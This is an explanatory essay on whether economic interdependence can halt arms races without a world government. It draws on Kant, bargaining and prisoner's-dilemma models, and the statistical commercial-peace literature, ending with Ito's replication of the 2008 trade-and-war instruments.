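# Can economic interdependence end arms races without a world government?

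## The claim, and what would have to be true for it to work

States are economically interdependent when breaking off trade, investment or supply would be costly to both sides. In an arms race, two or more rivals build up military capability, each largely in response to the others. Since the eighteenth century, philosophers, politicians and economists have argued that commerce makes states more peaceful. A bolder version of the argument holds that commerce can also end arms races, because rivals with enough to lose will stop arming against each other even if no higher authority forces them to.

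That claim competes with two others. One is world government, an authority above states that can make binding rules on arms and enforce them against any state. Its critics fear that nothing could restrain such an authority. The other is arms control, in which rivals stay independent, agree on limits by treaty, and rely on their own inspectors and the threat to resume building if the other side cheats. The economic approach leaves states sovereign, as arms control does, and penalises misbehaviour, as a government would, but it does so by withdrawing a benefit rather than using force. In its most deliberate form, it requires a club, a group of states that gives its members a benefit and withholds it from those who break its rules.

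Most scholars have studied narrower claims, which concern war and don't directly cover weapons. The commercial peace is the claim that trade and open markets make war between states less likely. The liberal peace is the wider claim that trade, democracy and international organisations together reduce war.

### Montesquieu and Kant

Montesquieu wrote in Book 20 of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that the natural effect of commerce is to incline nations to peace. Two nations that trade come to depend on each other, he reasoned, because one has an interest in buying and the other in selling. He did not think commerce did the same for individuals. He complained that people moved only by the commercial spirit put a price on every human action and moral virtue.

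Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) deals more directly with arms. Kant argues that standing armies threaten other states by always being ready for war and lead them to compete in numbers of armed men, "and there is no limit to this". An armed peace eventually becomes a heavier burden than a short war, so a ruler may attack to be rid of the expense. In the essay's *First Supplement*, Kant predicts that the spirit of commerce, which he considers incompatible with war, will sooner or later prevail in every state, and that governments will promote peace for financial reasons, "without any moral urge". He rejects a single power over all states because he thinks it would end in a "soulless despotism" and then in anarchy. He wants a league of free states, with no power to coerce its members.

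Kant supports the commercial peace less fully than his famous line about commerce suggests. He did not rely on trade alone. He also called for a league of states and for republican governments, whose citizens would hesitate to start a war they would have to pay for, and this combination is roughly the liberal peace. He also saw that trade can fund armies by making countries richer, a problem that no version of the theory since 1795 has solved. He wanted to forbid states to borrow for their quarrels, because he regarded England's credit system as a war chest larger than the treasure of all other states. He thought that even a state piling up treasure would look to its neighbours as if it were preparing to attack.

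### Peace can mean three different things

When somebody claims that trade brought peace to two rivals, they may mean that the rivals did not fight, that they stopped arming against each other, or that they became friends. Two states can go for decades without fighting while both build weapons as fast as they can afford to. An arms race can also stop because one side runs out of money, while the two remain hostile and start building again as soon as that side's finances recover. In a settled friendship, neither government plans for a war with the other, and each can watch the other buy weapons without buying more itself.

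Kant drew part of this distinction. He called a treaty a mere truce if the exhausted rulers who signed it quietly kept old claims to press at a better moment. He also held that states with no law between them live under a constant threat of war, even when nobody is fighting.

The distinction between fighting and arming matters because the large statistical studies mostly count wars and lesser military clashes. A finding that trading states fight less would not show that they arm less, since trade could prevent a war without ending the arms race.

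### Four ways commerce might restrain a state

The oldest mechanism is the opportunity cost of war, which is what a state gives up by fighting, including gains from trade. Schneider's *Economics and Conflict* (a review published in 2010 and updated in 2023) credits the economist Solomon Polachek with the first formal version, in 1980, which measures the loss from hostility as the welfare a country gives up when its trade stops. Schneider fairly objects that the simple form of this argument assumes away what it was supposed to explain, because no rational government would ever choose war if it always lost more than it gained.

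Arms races pose a second difficulty, because building a battleship usually does not interrupt trade. War tends to, although states have often traded with an enemy while fighting. A government can therefore keep selling to its rival and arming against it for years, and it loses that trade only if war breaks out.

Interdependence could also work through domestic interests. Exporters, importers and banks with money abroad lose when relations break down, so they press their governments to keep the peace. Kant's argument about republics is similar, since citizens must make sacrifices in a war that a ruler who treats the state as his property can avoid. But business lobbies don't always favor peace in the way one would expect. Weapons makers lobby too, and Schneider describes a model he built with Schulze in which firms that compete with imports oppose military involvement, while exporters tolerate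 it until its costs exceed their gains from the market opening that accompanies it. In such a country, a government that listens to its generals may choose both freer trade and low-level military adventures.

A third mechanism concerns information. In a crisis, any government can claim that it is ready to fight, so others learn little from the claim. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001) argue in *Investing in the Peace* that economic ties give governments a more believable way to communicate. A government can show that it cares about the issue by visibly accepting a financial loss instead of sending troops. They think capital markets do this better than trade in goods because investors react to political risk very quickly.

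Their clearest example is the Suez crisis. British and French forces attacked Egypt on 31 October 1956, after President Nasser had nationalised the canal. On 5 November the United States began selling pounds. Its Treasury secretary told London that the selling would continue, and that Britain would get no help from the International Monetary Fund, until it obeyed the United Nations resolution and withdrew. Britain ordered a ceasefire the next day. Gartzke and his co-authors read this as a signal of American resolve, but it looks at least as much like coercion of a weaker ally whose currency was in trouble. Britain may have given way because of the damage itself, whatever it learned about American resolve. They tell a similar story about the Agadir crisis of 1911, when French and British withdrawals of money from German banks preceded a German concession over Morocco. The Suez example is about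 stopping a war that had already begun, and no government in either crisis agreed to build fewer weapons.

The last mechanism is to make conquest less profitable. Norman Angell, the writer who made the case famous before 1914, held that military conquest does not pay in a modern economy. An occupier can keep most of the value of a seized coalfield, but much less of the value of a banking centre, which depends on skilled people, credit and foreign customers that can leave. Where this is true, a state has less to gain from attacking and its neighbour has less reason to fear attack. However, Schneider cites a 2018 model by the political scientist James Fearon in which the gains from trade reduce arming by making the existing peace more valuable, but also increase it by making each country a richer target.

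### The bargaining model

Knowing why states fight helps show what these mechanisms can do. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), an earlier and much better known article, Fearon argued that because war destroys lives and property, both sides would have done better to agree beforehand to whatever settlement it ends in. He asked what prevents them from doing so. He did not accept the lack of a world government as a sufficient answer, because it explains why states are free to use force but not why they fail to find a deal that both prefer to fighting.

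Suppose that states A and B dispute something worth 100, that each has an even chance of winning a war, and that a war would cost each of them 10. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to either state. Neither should accept less than 40, so any split that gives A between 40 and 60 is better than war for both. In Fearon's own example, war costs each side $20, which gives a range from about $30 to $70. In general, if the prize is worth 1, A's chance of winning is p, and war would cost the two states c_A and c_B, the bargaining range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B.

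Now suppose A and B trade, and war would destroy trade worth 15 to each. The cost of war rises from 10 to 25, the value of fighting falls from 40 to 25, and the range widens to 25–75. The same arithmetic works for the other mechanisms. If there is no trade but the winner can extract only 40 of the original 100 by conquest, fighting is worth 0.5 × 40 − 10 = 10, and the range is 10–90.

But a peaceful deal already existed when the range was 40 to 60. Widening it can help only if something was keeping the two states from finding a deal in the narrower range. Fearon names two such obstacles.

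One is private information. Each government knows its own strength and determination better than its rival does, and gains by exaggerating them. Suppose A and B each believe they have a 70 per cent chance of winning. If war would cost each side 10, each insists on at least 60, and the two demands exceed the 100 available. If war would cost each side 25, each insists on only 45, so a deal is possible. By raising the cost of war, trade can therefore leave room for a deal despite some mutual overconfidence. In this setting, a deal remains possible as long as the two sides' combined war costs, in points out of 100, are larger than the amount by which their estimated chances of winning add up to more than 100 per cent.

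The other obstacle is commitment, which trade does less to overcome. Suppose that A and B are evenly matched today, but A is about to acquire a weapon that will raise its chance of winning to 90 per cent. If B fights now, with trade at stake, it can expect 50 − 25 = 25. If B waits, fighting will be worth less than nothing to it, and A will be able to demand the entire prize. A may promise to be generous later, but no one can enforce the promise. Unless A can hand over something now that it cannot take back, B does better to attack, even at the loss of trade. Powell (2006) found in several kinds of conflict that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war even though peaceful bargains exist. States that race for a decisive weapon are trying to produce such a shift.

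The model also shows why an arms race can go on during peace. The split A can get depends on p, its chance of winning a war, even if no war happens. If A arms while B does not, and p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the range moves from 40–60 to 60–80. A gets a better deal without fighting. With trade, the range moves from 25–75 to 45–95, also a shift of 20 points. Trade has made war less attractive but left weapons just as useful for bargaining. Fearon granted, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, that the absence of a higher authority may well foster arms races. His argument that states can avoid war without such an authority does not carry over to arming.

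### The objection of Morrow and Gartzke

Even the claim about war has a problem. A's diplomats can see B's trade statistics as well as their own. If they know that B would now accept as little as 25 where it once insisted on 40, they can ask for more. In *How Could Trade Affect Conflict?*, Morrow (1999) argues that a state considering a dispute is more cautious because it has more to lose from a war, but also more tempted because its target has more to lose too and is therefore more likely to make concessions. Morrow concludes that the net effect is indeterminate.

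Gartzke and colleagues go further and argue that opportunity costs generally do not change the risk of war. In their example, A makes one offer, which B either accepts or fights. The prize is again 100 and the odds are even. A's war costs are 20, and B's are between 0 and 40, but only B knows the exact figure. A offers 30, so B fights if its costs are below 20. They then add a benefit from trade, worth 10 to each state as long as there is peace. A now offers 20, because 20 plus the benefit of 10 is worth as much to B as 30 was before. B still fights if its costs are below 20, and A keeps 10 more of the prize if B accepts.

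The example's numbers do not quite support the conclusion. If B's costs are equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, an offer of 30 leads to war half the time and earns A 50 on average. A's best offer is 40, which leads to war only a quarter of the time and earns A 52.5. Once the trade benefit exists, 40 is still A's best offer and every B accepts it, so in this version trade cuts the risk of war from a quarter to zero. A also loses 10 if the talks fail, which gives it its own reason not to offer less.

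Schneider reports that Polachek and Xiang showed in 2010 that the opportunity costs of interdependence can deter war or make it less likely in a model where states have incomplete information. Spaniel and Malone, he adds, argued in 2019 that this result holds when a state is uncertain about the military costs of the conflict but fails when the state is uncertain about the size of the prize. So in theory, whether trade lowers the risk of a given war depends on what the two governments do not know about each other.

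Gartzke and his co-authors allow one exception. If war would cost B between 50 and 90 when its expected winnings are 50, B will concede anything rather than fight. They expect economic ties to make war that costly only in minor disputes, because losing trade is seldom as disastrous as nuclear war. In any case, a peace in which one state always concedes is a strange one, and that state's government could obviously respond by arming.

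Unequal dependence makes that remedy more attractive. Suppose A would lose only 5 from a break in trade and B would lose 15, on top of the 10 each would lose from war. The range becomes 35 to 75, and its middle moves from 50 to 55, in A's favour. The economist Albert Hirschman warned in 1945 that a state could use unequal dependence to increase its influence over its partners. Schneider notes that R. Harrison Wagner replied in 1988 by showing that the less dependent side does not automatically get its way. Still, a government that merely fears such pressure may trade less or arm more.

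### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

A race needs a model of its own, because the choice in question is whether to build weapons and not whether to use them. The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. With some illustrative payoffs, the first number in each cell going to the state that chooses the row:

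| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If its rival doesn't arm, a state gets 4 by arming and 3 by not arming. If its rival arms, the state gets 2 by arming and 1 by not arming. Each state therefore arms, and both get 2, although both would get 3 if neither armed.

Arms control relies on repetition to change the incentives in this table. If the game continues year after year, and each state promises to arm permanently if the other ever arms, cheating gains 1 in the first year (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). Restraint is then worth keeping up if each state gives next year at least half the weight it gives this year. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) is the classic study of how cooperation survives under such conditions without a central authority. If arming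 alone is worth 10 instead of 4, the gain from cheating rises to 7, and next year has to count for at least seven eighths as much as this one. Both thresholds also assume that the rival notices within the year and can still catch up. If the first state to finish a weapon wins permanently, its rival has no later chance to punish it.

A club changes the payoffs. Suppose membership gives each state a benefit b on condition that it does not arm, and a state that arms loses the benefit with probability q. Arming then carries an expected penalty of q × b. Against a restrained rival, restraint yields 3 + b and arming yields 4 + (1 − q)b, so restraint is better if q × b is greater than 1. Against a rival that arms, restraint yields 1 + b and arming yields 2 + (1 − q)b, which gives the same condition. If it holds, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the two states need no treaty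 or trust between them. The benefit must be worth more than 2 if a state that arms has an even chance of losing it, and more than 10 if the chance is one in ten.

If the payoff from arming alone is again 10, the two conditions have different thresholds. Restraint against a rival that arms still requires only that q × b exceed 1. Restraint against a rival that holds back now requires q × b to exceed 7, because arming against that rival yields 10 rather than 3. With an even chance of detection, the benefit must then exceed 14, more than four times the value of mutual restraint. If q × b is between 1 and 7, each state prefers to arm if the other does not and to hold back if the other does. One of them will probably end up armed, and each will want to be the armed one.

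Fear can lead states to arm just as greed can. If being left behind means subjugation, worth −5 instead of 1, a state will restrain itself while its rival arms only if q × b exceeds 7, even if arming alone is still worth only 4.

Ordinary trade does badly on this test. Its benefit, b, may be large, but trading partners do not normally cut each other off over a shipyard or a missile programme, so q is close to zero and the product of the two is too small to restrain anyone. A club has to make the benefit conditional, and its members have to expel offenders even though they lose a customer or a supplier by doing so. So q depends on both the chance that the other members find out and the chance that they act when they do.

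For any pair of rivals, then, we need to estimate the size of the benefit, the chance of detection followed by expulsion, and the prize for winning. Trade figures give a rough idea of the benefit. Estimating the chance of detection requires knowing what inspectors or spies could see at the time and whether the partners had ever punished anyone. The prize is the hardest to establish because it depends on what each government believed it would gain by getting ahead, and governments have been badly wrong about that.

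## Trade and war in the first large studies

In the 1990s, political scientists began testing the commercial peace on large data sets, asking whether pairs of states that trade more have fewer disputes and wars. They did not try to estimate what a state gains by winning an arms race, or whether its trading partners would punish it for arming. An arms race appears in their data only if the rivals also threaten or fight each other.

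### Counting disputes

The worldwide number of military disputes is a poor guide to whether trade prevents war, because it also depends on how many states there are. Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, points out that the number of disputes has not fallen since the Second World War, although trade and investment ties have deepened. Over the same period, the number of states has more than doubled, and the number of pairs that could quarrel has grown faster still. Researchers therefore compare pairs of states, usually by the dyad-year, which is one pair in one year. France and Germany in 1905 are one observation, and the same pair in 1906 is another. A hundred states form 4,950 pairs, which over a century yield almost half a million observations, nearly all of them without a dispute.

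The disputes come from the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic catalogue of conflicts between states since 1816. A militarized interstate dispute is a threat, display or use of force between states. The project's coders grade hostility from 1 to 5, where 1 means no military action, 2 a threat, 3 a display of force such as a mobilisation, 4 a use of force, and 5 a war with at least 1,000 military deaths.

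Level 4, the use of force, is a very broad category. Oneal and Russett (2001), in *Causes of Peace*, note that it includes the Peruvian navy's repeated seizures of American fishing boats in waters Peru claimed, even though these carried little risk of armed conflict. News coverage also distorts the count, because Western papers would report shots across a West European border but might well miss the same thing in Africa. To get around both problems, Oneal and Russett also separately analyse fatal disputes, in which at least one member of the armed forces died.

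The scale does not include building weapons. These studies do include armed strength, but as part of a control for relative power, usually the ratio of the stronger state's capabilities to the weaker state's. If two evenly matched rivals both double their forces, that ratio stays at one to one, so an arms race in which both sides build up at the same rate would not show up in these measures.

The same billion dollars of trade matters more to a small economy than to a large one, so Oneal and Russett add up a country's exports to and imports from its partner and divide the total by its GDP. They use the figure for the less dependent of the two states, on the theory that it has less to lose and is freer to attack. If two countries with GDPs of 1,000 and 100 do 10 worth of trade with each other, their ratios are 1 and 10 per cent, and the pair scores 1.

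Neighbours trade more than distant states do, and they also have more to fight over. Anyone who ignored geography would find trade and fighting going together even if neither caused the other. So researchers control for distance and shared borders, and usually for alliances, democracy and relative power as well. Because each dyad-year either has a dispute or does not, most of them fit a logistic model. If p is the chance of a dispute, then

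log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × trade + c × democracy + d × distance + …

A negative b means that disputes become less likely as trade rises, with the other variables in the equation held constant. Most disagreements in this literature are about which other variables to include.

### The liberal result

John Oneal and Bruce Russett, political scientists at Alabama and Yale, built the research programme that other scholars argued with. In *The Liberal Peace* (1996), Oneal and colleagues found that economically important trade went with fewer disputes between 1950 and 1985. Oneal and Russett reached the same conclusion for those years in *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), which looked only at "politically relevant" pairs of countries, those that share a border or include a great power. In *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace* (1998), Russett, Oneal and Davis added shared membership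 of international organisations to trade and democracy, completing the set of three influences on peace that they drew from Kant. In their model, raising both a pair's trade ratio and the trend in that ratio by one standard deviation lowered the estimated chance of a dispute by 38 per cent.

The 2001 paper covers a much longer period, 1885 to 1992, and nearly 10,000 pairs. It leaves out all but the first year of each world war, for which trade figures are fragmentary. Oneal and Russett estimate a pair's chance of a fatal dispute in a given year from its trade, democracy, shared memberships, relative power, alliances and fatal disputes over the previous seven years.

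As an illustration, they take two neighbouring minor powers with no alliance, no recent fatal dispute, little democracy and little trade, and estimate their risk of a fatal dispute at 0.86 per cent a year. If their trade rises from the tenth to the ninetieth percentile of neighbouring pairs, the risk falls to 0.58 per cent, a reduction of 32 per cent. The same rise in shared memberships cuts the risk by 43 per cent, and in democracy by 86 per cent. Trade has the smallest effect of the three and the weakest statistical support. If trade had no effect, a result as strong as theirs would occur by chance a little under three times in a hundred, compared with less than once in a thousand for the other two. In a book published the same year, they reported that trade reduced the risk of disputes of all kinds by 43 per cent, but they used a different model and comparison, so the two figures for trade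 do not measure the same thing.

Percentage reductions like these are small in absolute terms because the yearly risk is already low. Suppose that one pair in 250 has a dispute in a given year, a risk of 0.4 per cent. A 30 per cent reduction brings that to 0.28 per cent. Among a thousand pairs, trade would prevent roughly one dispute a year and leave about three. The difference adds up over 40 years. If each year's risk is independent of the last, the chance of at least one dispute in that time falls from about 15 per cent to about 11. For Oneal and Russett's two neighbours, the chance of a fatal dispute over the same period falls from about 29 per cent to about 21. A foreign minister might well want that reduction but would still need to plan for war.

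### Barbieri's opposite result

Barbieri (1996) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Economic Interdependence*, published in the same issue of the *Journal of Peace Research* as *The Liberal Peace*. She studied 14,341 dyad-years between 1870 and 1938, with 270 disputes and 14 wars, and found that extensive economic ties made disputes more likely and had no influence on wars. Low to moderate ties reduced disputes, most clearly between partners that depended on each other about equally, but very heavy dependence raised the risk of disputes whether it was equal or not.

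Barbieri's finding about wars is weaker than it sounds, because with only 14 wars she could easily have missed a large effect. Suppose that half of the dyad-years had heavy trade and that heavy trade halved the risk of war. About nine of the wars would then fall among the light traders and five among the heavy traders. If trade made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance more than four times in ten.

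Her finding about disputes rests on many more cases, and the reasons it differs from the liberal one lie in choices that both sides made openly:

| | Oneal and Russett | Barbieri |
|---|---|---|
| **Years** | 1885–1992 | 1870–1938 |
| **Trade measure** | Trade with the partner as a share of GDP | Trade with the partner as a share of all trade |
| **Controls for geography** | Shared border and distance | Shared border |
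| **Control for great powers** | Yes | No |
| **More trade goes with** | Fewer disputes | More disputes, if ties are extensive |

The trade measure and the GDP measure can rank two pairs of countries in opposite order. Suppose a closed economy with a GDP of 100 trades only 4, of which 3 goes to one neighbour. Its dependence on that neighbour is 75 per cent by Barbieri's measure and 3 per cent by Oneal and Russett's. An open economy of the same size that trades 60, with 6 going to a rival, scores 10 per cent and 6 per cent. If the opportunity cost of war restrains governments, the GDP measure is better, since losing the neighbour's trade would do the closed economy little harm. However, the GDP measure depends on how large the two countries are. Hegre (2004), in *Size Asymmetry, Trade, and Militarized Conflict*, proposed a measure unaffected by differences in size, and concluded that trade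 most clearly reduces the incentive to fight when the two states are of similar size.

Geography probably matters as much. Two states a few hundred miles apart will trade and quarrel more than two on opposite sides of the world, but a control for shared borders does not distinguish between these pairs if neither shares a border. Great powers also trade and get into disputes with everybody. Leaving out either distance or great-power status makes trade look more dangerous than it is.

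The results can also depend on which pairs of countries are included. In *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, Russett and Oneal (1999) reran their critics' models on data for 1950 to 1992 and found the pacifying effect among politically relevant pairs but not among all pairs. Their 2001 study, however, found an effect among all pairs, and it cites tests by Bennett and Stam, also on all pairs, in which trade went with peace in nine of twelve models. The sample can matter because two small, distant countries that never trade or fight count as evidence against the commercial peace, even though they never had the means to fight each other.

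### Comparing a pair with itself

All these studies treat dyad-years as more or less separate evidence, which they plainly are not, because two countries at peace in 1962 are likely to be at peace in 1963. In 1998 the political scientist Nathaniel Beck and his co-authors controlled for the number of years since a pair's last dispute, and the effect of trade disappeared but the effect of democracy remained. Oneal and Russett replied that trade falls when a dispute breaks out and recovers slowly as merchants regain confidence, so controlling for years of peace absorbs part of trade's effect. They added that the effect returns with data covering a longer period or with other models. Their reply is fair, but in making it they concede that peace makes trade grow.

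Donald Green, Soo Yeon Kim and David Yoon made a broader criticism in *Dirty Pool* (2001). Norway and Sweden have traded heavily and stayed at peace, while India and Pakistan have traded little and fought several wars. Comparing the two pairs suggests that trade promotes peace, but the dispute over Kashmir may explain the difference. To remove such lasting differences, they used fixed effects, which replace the single constant a in the equation with a separate constant for each pair. The estimate of b then depends on whether a pair such as India and Pakistan has fewer disputes in the years when it trades more. Using data for 1951 to 1992, they found that neither trade nor joint democracy reduced disputes.

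King, in *Proper Nouns and Methodological Propriety*, warned that if the critics were right, most statistical work on military conflict would be invalid. Oneal and Russett answered in *Clear and Clean* (2001) that 42 years were too few, because trade, democracy and disputes varied too little within most pairs of countries over that time. When they ran fixed effects on data from 1886 to 1992, trade was again associated with peace. They also doubted that fixed effects suit such data at all. Most pairs never have a dispute, and those pairs drop out of the calculation because they have no variation to explain.

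Neither side fully won the argument. A longer period gives the method more data, but it also makes it less plausible that a pair's hidden differences stay the same. Whatever divided France and Germany in 1886 had probably gone by 1992. Even so, Green and his co-authors were asking the right question for anyone who wants to use trade as a policy. A government cannot turn India and Pakistan into Norway and Sweden, so it needs to know whether the same two rivals would behave better if they traded more.

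Treating different pairs of countries as independent is also a problem. When Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, Britain and France declared war within days, and a data set of pairs records several disputes that arose from a single decision. *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies* models these links directly. It concludes that much of the usual statistical association comes from geographical closeness and connections among disputes, and that the Kantian variables lose most of their statistical power once both are taken into account.

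### Does peace cause trade?

Merchants avoid places where their ships may be sunk, and governments restrict trade with enemies. If conflict reduces trade, the two will be negatively correlated even if trade does nothing to prevent conflict. Economists call this problem endogeneity. A third factor that drives both trade and peace would create the same problem.

Oneal and Russett used data from past years to try to account for the possibility that disputes reduce trade, rather than the reverse. They followed the economist Clive Granger's reasoning that if past trade and past disputes together predict today's disputes better than past disputes alone, trade may be a cause. This test can mislead because traders can anticipate a crisis. If they pull out two years before it, the fall in trade will predict the crisis without having caused it.

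The two authors also pointed out that a dispute reduced trade between the two states by only 8 per cent, much less than the effect they found in the other direction. They took this as modest evidence that trade causes peace, but such a small reduction is also a problem for the theory. If trade with a rival is worth 1 per cent of GDP and a dispute reduces that trade by 8 per cent, the loss is 0.08 per cent of GDP, which a government willing to risk its soldiers would scarcely notice. A war would reduce trade far more, but most of the cases in these studies are not wars.

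Another approach is to estimate both directions at once:

conflict = a × trade + other causes of conflict

trade = b × conflict + other causes of trade

To separate trade's effect on conflict from conflict's effect on trade, researchers need a factor that directly affects one but not the other, and they can disagree about which factors qualify. In 2004, Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny reported that conflict reduces trade but trade does not reduce conflict, and a second team soon reported the same. Hegre, Oneal and Russett reworked both teams' models in *Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010). They argued that one team had not properly controlled for country size. Large countries trade more and also get into more disputes, so a poor control for size hides any calming effect of trade. With better controls, they found that trade and conflict each reduced the other, even after allowing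 for traders who expect violence.

Earlier that year, Keshk, Reuveny and Pollins had reexamined proximity, country size and the choice of measures. They still concluded that peace lets trade flourish and not the reverse, according to a press summary of their paper, *For better trade, give peace a chance* (2010). So two experienced teams examined much the same issues in the same year and reached opposite conclusions. When the answer depends this much on how researchers control for country size, the data probably cannot settle it without other evidence, such as the changes in trade unrelated to conflict that Martin, Mayer and Thoenig and later economists looked for.

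### The capitalist peace

Some critics accept that market economies fight less but deny that trade is the reason. Schneider and Barbieri (1999), in *Globalization and Peace*, noted that recent formal models predicted that trade would have a negligible effect on conflict or even increase it, while much of the statistical work found that trade reduced it directly. This discrepancy would make sense if the statistical studies were picking up the effect of something else that accompanies trade.

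Gartzke's 2001 article with Li and Boehmer found that measures of money and finance predicted peace more reliably than measures of trade. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), he attributed peace more to open capital markets and economic development than to either trade or democracy. His reasons were much like Angell's point that conquest brings little profit in a modern economy and Gartzke's own earlier point that financial losses signal resolve.

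Oneal and Russett had partly answered the point about signalling by finding that interdependent states have fewer minor disputes as well as fewer fatal ones. If economic ties only helped governments communicate in a crisis, these states might still get into minor disputes and settle them before anyone died. Any signalling must therefore happen before either side makes a military threat. A more basic difficulty is that capital markets are at least as prone to reverse causation as trade, because investors leave when they expect a war and governments preparing for one impose capital controls. Still, if Gartzke is right, a trade agreement between two hostile states would do little for peace unless they also opened their financial markets or grew richer.

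### What the 2025 review concludes

Hover, Buchenrieder and Sokolsky (2025), in *Economic interdependence and the likelihood of war*, reviewed studies published between 1977 and 2022 to see why they disagree. They conclude that researchers have neglected moderators, conditions that strengthen, weaken or reverse the link between trade and war. They side with neither the liberals nor the realists.

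The earlier findings suggest that the effect of trade depends on the relationship between the two states. Hegre expected trade to matter most between states of similar size, and Barbieri found that moderate trade ties reduced conflict while very heavy ones increased it. For arms races, the most important condition is whether the two states are already rivals. Most of the thousands of pairs in a large study never had anything to fight about, so we can't tell from the average whether trade restrains the few that do.

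## Studies that try to isolate the effect of trade

Economists joined this debate later than political scientists and concentrated on the problem that peace also causes trade. They usually address it with an instrumental variable, something that changes how much two states trade but affects conflict between them only through that trade. Suppose a new canal halves the cost of shipping between two countries that had no part in building it. If they then trade more and clash less than similar pairs that do not use the canal, their earlier good relations cannot explain the extra trade. Such clear cases are rare, and anyone who proposes an instrument has to persuade sceptics that it could not have affected war and peace in some other way.

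### Trade with a rival and trade with everyone else

In *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), Martin, Mayer and Thoenig ask why globalisation has not pacified the world if trade pacified Western Europe. Openness to trade rose in the decades before 1914, a period of many military conflicts that ended in a world war. Between the wars, trade and the frequency of conflict both collapsed. In the 1990s trade grew very fast, but the three economists saw no clear drop in conflict, even after allowing for the larger number of states.

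"Make Trade Not War?" distinguishes bilateral openness, a state's trade with a given partner relative to its GDP, from multilateral openness, its trade with all other countries relative to GDP. Trade with a rival raises the economic losses from a war against it, while trade with other countries reduces them, because those countries can supply substitutes for the rival's goods.

In their model, a dispute breaks out and the two governments negotiate with the private information that Fearon described. Each is tempted to exaggerate its prospects in a war, but also has a reason to play them down, since exaggeration may wreck the talks. When war would be only slightly worse than peace, the temptation to exaggerate prevails and the dispute escalates. Provided the uncertainty is not too large, they put the chance of escalation at

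1 − (P − W)² / (4 × V² × W_A × W_B)

where P is the two countries' combined welfare at peace, W_A and W_B are what each can expect from war, W is the sum of those two, and V measures how much each government knows that the other does not. The gap between P and W is the joint opportunity cost of war. Because the formula squares it, halving that cost cuts the subtracted term to roughly a quarter.

Gartzke and colleagues based their doubts about opportunity costs on an example in which one state makes a single offer. In the model by Martin and colleagues, the two states choose in advance the way of negotiating that serves them best, provided either can walk out at any time. Trade between them still lowers the risk of war.

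The effect of trade with third countries depends on how well their goods replace the rival's. Suppose a country spends 10 per cent of its income on a neighbour's goods and would lose them in a war. If buyers switch between countries' goods fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution of 5) and wages stay the same, the loss is about 2.6 per cent of real income. If the country opens to trade with the rest of the world and the neighbour's share falls to 5 per cent, the loss is about 1.3 per cent. When both neighbours have diversified, each has less reason to make the concession that would settle a border dispute.

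All this assumes that a war leaves trade with third countries intact. Martin and colleagues found that a conflict significantly raised the cost of trade between the two opponents but not the cost of their trade with others. Most of the opponents in their data were not great powers, though. If third countries imposed sanctions, or fighting closed a major sea route, a war would disrupt trade with the whole world, and multilateral openness would restrain a government too. A club that expels aggressors is meant to restrain governments in this way.

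Their data cover disputes and wars between 1950 and 2000. They found that bilateral openness lowered the risk of conflict and multilateral openness raised it, whether they added control variables, compared each pair of countries with itself over time, or used instrumental variables. Both kinds of trade grew between 1970 and 2000. For countries less than 1,000 km apart, they estimate that the net effect raised the probability of conflict by around 20 per cent, so a yearly risk of 1 per cent would rise to about 1.2 per cent. For distant pairs the net effect was very small. They point out that the average distance between countries in conflict halved between 1950 and 2000, which fits their account. Decolonisation could also explain this, and more simply, because it created dozens of states with disputed borders and little ability to fight far from home.

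Their model also implies that globalisation makes a world war less likely. They had no world war after 1950 on which to test that.

Lee and Pyun (2016), in *Does Trade Integration Contribute to Peace?*, studied the same half-century but reached a different conclusion about multilateral trade. They found that trade between two countries and openness to global trade were both associated with fewer conflicts, although global openness helped neighbours less than distant pairs. The other study also found that global openness was least beneficial for neighbours, but it concluded that the effect was harmful.

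Much older evidence also counts against the idea that trade with third parties encourages war. For European rivals in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, trade with the Americas was trade with a third party. In *Atlantic Trade and the Decline of Conflict in Europe*, Ahsan, Panza and Song lacked direct trade figures, so they inferred trade from how closely wheat prices on the two sides of the ocean moved together, and used changes in wind patterns as an instrument. They conclude that Atlantic trade helped to pacify Europe between 1640 and 1850. They also report smaller militaries, and theirs is one of the few studies of this type to address arming. Their findings may not contradict the modern results, because a European war usually put Atlantic shipping at risk, so this trade could raise the cost of war in a way that trade with third countries did not after 1950.

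The measure may also be flawed. Yakovlev and Spleen, whose argument Ito sets out, object that a large volume of trade with other countries shows that a state is open, not that it can replace a particular partner. They prefer an index of concentration, the sum of the squares of each partner's share of a state's trade. A state that trades equally with ten partners scores 0.1, and one that does 90 per cent of its trade with one partner and 10 per cent with another scores 0.82. Multiplying the index by trade with the rival gives a better idea of what the state would lose if that trade stopped.

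### The 2008 instruments and Ito's replication

Martin and colleagues used two instruments, the Generalised System of Preferences and remoteness. Under the Generalised System of Preferences, rich countries charge lower tariffs on goods from poor ones. This raises trade between the two countries, and because eligibility depends mainly on poverty, it should have little to do with whether they are about to fight. Remoteness also raises trade between neighbours. Australia and New Zealand have few other suppliers nearby, so they trade more with each other than they would if they were the same distance apart in the middle of Europe.

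Both instruments could be flawed. Governments attach political conditions to tariff preferences, and American law bars most communist countries from the American scheme, which ties the tariff instrument to the Cold War. Remote pairs of countries may have fewer neighbours who could mediate or join a conflict than central pairs do. The tariff instrument also applies mainly to pairs of one rich and one poor country, and the best-known arms races have not been between such pairs.

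Ito found a more basic problem when he ran the code made available for the 2008 paper. The variable for tariff preferences should take only the values 0, 1 and 2, but it also had values such as 5 and 8. An instrument must predict trade before it can be used to estimate trade's effect on conflict, and the corrected variable no longer did so reliably. Its estimated effect on trade was insignificant or had the wrong sign. The resulting estimates of trade's effect on conflict were also insignificant, and some had the opposite sign to the one in the 2008 paper. Remoteness was no better as an instrument, and Ito stopped using instruments altogether.

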